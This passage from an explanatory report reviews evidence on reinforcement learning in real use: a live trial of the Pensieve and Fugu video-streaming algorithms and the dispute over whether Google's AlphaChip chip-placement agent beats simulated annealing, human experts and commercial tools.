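Pensieve stalled slightly less than buffer-based control but had worse picture quality, and the difference in stalling could easily be chance. Yan and colleagues found that only 4 percent of streams stalled, so even with more than two years of video per algorithm, the confidence intervals extended 13 to 21 percent either side of each average. The gains of 12 to 25 percent claimed for Pensieve in earlier work came from much shorter tests.

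Comparing picture quality is somewhat unfair to Pensieve, because its reward counts bitrate instead of SSIM. But buffer-based control beat it on bitrate too. The team had also asked Pensieve's developers how to deploy it, trained six versions on their advice and used the best.

Pensieve performed much better in an emulator, which replayed recorded connection speeds to real video players. It stalled less there than any of the other algorithms. The emulator used a fixed network delay, and the recorded speeds were distributed differently from those of Puffer's viewers.

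The researchers then retrained Pensieve in simulation on connection speeds from real Puffer sessions. In a month-long test in early 2020, the new version beat the original but was still significantly worse than buffer-based control and Fugu. Recordings of connection speeds leave out some of the network's behaviour, such as how download speed varies with chunk size.

Real data made a much larger difference to Fugu. A version trained in the emulator performed worse on real connections than every other algorithm in the test. Fugu's network has an easier learning problem than Pensieve because it predicts download times, and the actual times are available within seconds. Training a reinforcement learning policy such as Pensieve requires detecting how a slightly different choice changes the reward. Yan and colleagues estimate that it takes about two years of streamed video to distinguish two algorithms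 whose true performance differs by 15 percent, so training such a policy on live viewers would be very slow.

The trial tested one policy on one website, and its results don't rule out better versions. Yan and colleagues say Pensieve could still be useful for similar recorded videos on familiar networks.

### The AlphaChip dispute

In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a reinforcement learning agent could lay out parts of a computer chip in under six hours. They called its layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". The agent, now known as AlphaChip, places large components such as memory blocks one at a time. When it has finished, software positions groups of smaller components and calculates a proxy cost from wire length, density and congestion. The agent receives a higher reward when this cost is lower.

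Engineers learn the final wire length, power use and timing only after other tools complete the chip design. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) points out that placement quality also depends on factors such as power delivery.

Critics argued that older methods work better than reinforcement learning. Their main example is simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it, along with some early changes that make it worse, so that it doesn't get stuck. An unpublished study from inside Google favoured this method in 2022, though a Google committee decided that the study's experiments did not support its conclusions. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) ran Google's released code and also favoured simulated annealing in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*.

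Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the original re-run had not tested their method properly. Their most important objection was that it left out pre-training, in which AlphaChip practises on other chip designs first. On one public design, they say, a pre-trained agent produced in 6 hours what an untrained one took 48 hours to approach. Cheng and colleagues then ran new tests that addressed the main objections:

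| Objection | Original re-run | Updated tests |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | None | Google's released model, pre-trained on 20 blocks of its own chips |
| Too little experience | 26 programs collecting data | 256, compared with Google's 512 |
| Training stopped too early | 200 rounds suggested by Google's code | 400 rounds for most tests |
| Outdated chip technology | 45 and 12 nanometres | 7 nanometres added |

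Simulated annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of nine combinations of design and technology. It also produced shorter wires than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven, although AlphaChip had better timing in more than half. On the two larger designs, human experts generally did better than AlphaChip on the final measures. A commercial tool usually produced the shortest wires.

These are the results for one of the larger designs at 7 nanometres. Lower is better in every column, and the timing shortfall adds up how late signals arrive:

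| Method | Proxy cost | Wire length | Timing shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained AlphaChip | 0.908 | 8.88 metres | 1,449 nanoseconds |
| Simulated annealing | 0.808 | 7.27 metres | 425 nanoseconds |
| Human expert | 1.186 | 6.52 metres | 357 nanoseconds |

The human expert's layout had the worst proxy score but the shortest wires and the best timing. Among 30 AlphaChip layouts for a smaller design, the proxy's rank correlation was 0.40 with final wire length but only 0.09 with the timing shortfall. Goldie and colleagues had answered an earlier version of this criticism by saying that proxies in machine learning often correlate only weakly with the real target. They are right, but a weak correlation also means that a good proxy score can't establish that a chip is better.

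Results also varied between training runs. Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the smaller design. Its proxy cost stayed between 0.934 and 0.965, while the timing shortfall ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Three runs with the same seed had shortfalls of 164, 228 and 355 nanoseconds, so fixing the seed did not make the result repeatable.

Pre-training helped in some cases. On a design with 532 large components, training from scratch failed, but Google's pre-trained model produced a good layout in 189 hours. Simulated annealing produced a slightly better layout in 10 hours on less hardware.

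The updated tests answer the objections about pre-training and training time fairly well, but they can't show how AlphaChip performs on Google's own designs, which are secret. Goldie and colleagues report a 2020 study of 20 blocks of Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), its AI chips. Engineers ranked layouts without knowing which method had produced them, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. It beat another on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. It also produced the best layout more often than human experts did. This is good evidence if the study was done as described, but outsiders can't check the results because Google says that licences prevent it from publishing comparisons with the commercial tools.

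Both sides have interests in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues invented AlphaChip. Kahng helped develop one of the older methods that they claimed to outperform in their *Nature* paper. Igor Markov, a coauthor of the unpublished Google study and a prominent critic, worked for a company that sells competing software. *Nature* investigated the original paper and in September 2024 published an addendum that, according to Goldie and colleagues, upheld the work. *Updates Spark Uproar*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the argument resumed within weeks, when Google publicized the method's new name and its use in chips.

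Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says AlphaChip produced "superhuman chip layouts" for three generations of TPU. Goldie and colleagues report 10 layouts in the first of these generations, 15 in the second and 25 in the third, plus 7 in a Google data-centre processor. They say the chip team took a long time to trust the method, even after it was beating human experts on the company's measures.

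This record shows that AlphaChip can produce layouts good enough for expensive commercial chips, and that Google's engineers chose them more often over time. Google has not published the alternative layouts or their final measurements, so outsiders cannot tell how much better or worse those chips would have been with another method. The layouts also cover only selected blocks of each chip. AlphaChip is a well-documented case of reinforcement learning in industrial use, but the public evidence does not support the claim that it outperforms the best conventional methods.
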